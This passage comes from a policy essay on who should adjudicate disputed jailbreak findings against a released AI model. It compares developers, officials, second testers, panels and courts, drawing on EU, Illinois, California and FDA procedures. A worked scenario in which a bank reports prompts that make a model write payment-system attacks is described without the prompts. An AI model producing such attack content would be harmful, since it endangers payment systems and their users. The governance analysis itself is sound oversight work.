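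The developer also receives the documents that the findings mention, with trade secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file, apart from the authorities' internal papers, if they promise not to show it to the developer. When American officials can't show a developer a partner's confidential report, they could similarly show it to an outside expert working for the developer.

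Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the EU's Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act. Under *Article 101*, the court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

Judges can review a disputed finding without repeating the attack. They can check whether the Commission had evidence, explained its decision and listened to the developer, and officials who expect that check are more likely to do all three from the start. Critics can fairly object that judges know little about jailbreaks and usually take more than a year to rule, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Going to court also doesn't automatically suspend a measure, although the developer can ask the court to suspend it.

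### How the five compare

| | Speed | Expertise | Impartiality | Developer's right to be heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hours | Knows the model best; may know little about attackers | Poor | Complete, but the tester may have none |
| Executive branch | Hours to days | Strong on threats; depends on the agency for testing | Free of the developer's interests, but open to political pressure | Whatever officials choose to allow |
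| Second tester | About a week, if access is ready | Strong on the test itself | Good, if neither side picks the tester alone | Good, if the developer helps set the terms |
| Standing panel | Weeks | Broad | Good, with strict rules on interests | None required before an EU alert |
| Regulator with court review | Days in an emergency; otherwise weeks or months | Can appoint experts | Fairly good, because a court can check it | Written reasons, a hearing and an appeal |

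### What audit laws add

Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to undergo yearly audits by private companies. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require outside audits of such developers. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

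The auditor checks whether the developer follows the act's rules on its "frontier AI framework", the published document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor then reports whether the developer complied and makes recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that detailed requirements cover auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report.

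None of these duties gives the auditor the authority to settle a dispute over a jailbreak. The auditor can report that the developer failed to comply even if the developer disagrees, and the developer can dispute that publicly or in any later legal case. An annual audit would also come far too late for a flaw reported three days after release.

The law could still help indirectly. Charnock and colleagues quote a provision requiring the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its protections against them. In that framework, a developer could promise to let a second tester retest any serious finding the developer rejects. The auditor could then check whether the developer kept that promise without deciding who was right about the jailbreak.

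Illinois also has a faster rule for actual incidents. Developers must report critical ones to the state within 72 hours, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The 72 hours start once the developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A developer that can't reproduce a flaw can argue that it has no such belief, so the reporting duty may not apply when the two sides disagree.

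California passed two laws later in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with the state and gave the public a way to report their misconduct. The legislature amended both bills, so the final rules may differ. Under the original SB 813, a certifier could withdraw its certificate even after losing the developer's trust, which gives it more influence than an auditor who can only write a report. Misconduct reports are useful mainly against dishonest or careless auditors, and wouldn't settle a disagreement between an honest auditor and an honest developer.

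Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of American public companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Like California's register, it would make auditors more trustworthy in general but would not decide whether a particular finding was correct.

### How drug companies appeal

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for scientific disagreements. Suppose its reviewers decide that a company hasn't shown a drug is safe, and the company thinks they misread a trial. The company first asks the official who signed the decision to reconsider. If that fails, it can appeal in writing to the next level of management, and then to the level above that.

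The FDA aims to answer 90% of these appeals within 30 calendar days. If the senior official needs outside advice, the answer may be a plan to get it, such as by consulting an advisory committee of experts. An official who rejects the appeal should give reasons and explain what the company could do to get a different decision. The official reviews the same evidence that the original reviewers had. Any new evidence goes to those reviewers first, which stops companies from saving their best data for the appeal.

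CAISI or the NSA could copy most of this process for severity grades. A developer would know whom to write to, when to expect an answer and what evidence might reverse the decision. The deadline for an AI model would have to be days instead of a month.

The comparison fails in several ways:

- **The default is different.** A new drug stays off the market while the company appeals, so patients are safe from it in the meantime. A released model stays on sale unless someone acts, so a slow appeal can favour either side.
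- **The product changes.** A drug has the same formula at the end of the appeal. A developer may have altered its model several times in 30 days.
- **The law sets a standard.** Drug companies must show that a drug is safe and effective. No American law defines how resistant to jailbreaks a model must be, so an appeals official would have nothing definite to apply.
- **Outsiders have a slower route.** The appeal is for the company. Someone else who thinks a drug is dangerous can petition the FDA, which has 180 days to respond, and even that response may be provisional.

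The appeal also stays inside the agency, where a senior official may be reluctant to overrule colleagues, although drug companies can eventually go to court. American drug law has an emergency rule much like the EU's. The health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug is an imminent hazard, but must then offer the company an expedited hearing.

### A flaw the developer can't reproduce

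Suppose a developer releases a model in America and Europe. Three days later, a bank that had early access tells the developer, the US government and the EU's AI Office that a series of prompts makes the model write working attacks on payment systems about one time in five. The developer tries the prompts ten times, and the model refuses each time.

The ten refusals are weaker evidence against the report than they seem. Suppose the developer's staff initially thought the report was 80% likely to be true. If it was true and they copied the bank's method correctly, an attack that works one time in five would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). By Bayes' rule, their confidence in the report should fall from 80% to 30%. But if there is also an even chance that they got the set-up wrong, so that the attack would never work for them, their confidence should fall only to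 69%. Twenty more refusals would reduce it only to 67%. They would learn much more by watching the bank carry out the attack.

The table shows what each decider could do, counting the day of the report as day 1. It assumes that the second tester already has an agreement and that the EU bodies work about as fast as their rules allow.

| | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Gets ten refusals and tells the bank it can't confirm the flaw | Finds its mistake, or closes the report | May have repaired the flaw; the public may never hear of it |
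| Executive branch | Can restrict the model at once, or ask CAISI and the NSA to test it | Under the CNAS process, may have a severity grade, though no deadline requires one | Has probably made a deal or kept the restriction |
| Second tester | Watches the bank's demonstration and agrees the terms | Has a success rate from a fresh set of attempts | Has attacked the repaired version |
| Standing panel | Members start drafting an alert | Votes, at the earliest | The AI Office has decided whether to act, unless it is waiting for information |
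| Regulator | Asks for documents; can order interim measures if it sees a likely infringement | Tells the developer what it proposes and why | Has heard the developer and can request a measure; a fine is still weeks away at least |

By day 7 the second tester can probably settle whether the finding is true. If the attack works in 12 of 60 attempts, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 11% to 32%, which fits the bank's claim. If it never works in 60 attempts with the bank's exact set-up, the true rate is probably below 5%. In that case either the bank made a mistake or the developer changed something, and the saved copy of the model should show which.

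To protect the payment systems, the developer can block the reported prompts on day 1 instead of waiting a week. It can do this even if it doubts that the prompts work, because blocking one odd series of prompts will inconvenience few honest customers. Officials should usually ask for this block before they restrict access to the whole model. They would have better grounds for a full restriction if there were evidence that criminals were already using the method, or if the bank showed that small changes in wording defeated the block.

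If officials restrict the model on day 1, they should give the developer written reasons that day and a hearing within the week. The restriction should expire after about two weeks unless the second tester has confirmed the flaw, and this deadline should be extended if the developer delays access. The deadline would give officials a reason to let someone check their evidence, and the possible extension would give the developer a reason to let the tester in quickly. If the tester confirms the flaw, CAISI or a panel can grade it on a scale chosen beforehand, and the government can decide by day 30 whether the repair is good enough to lift the restriction. A developer that still disagrees should be able to challenge that decision in court.
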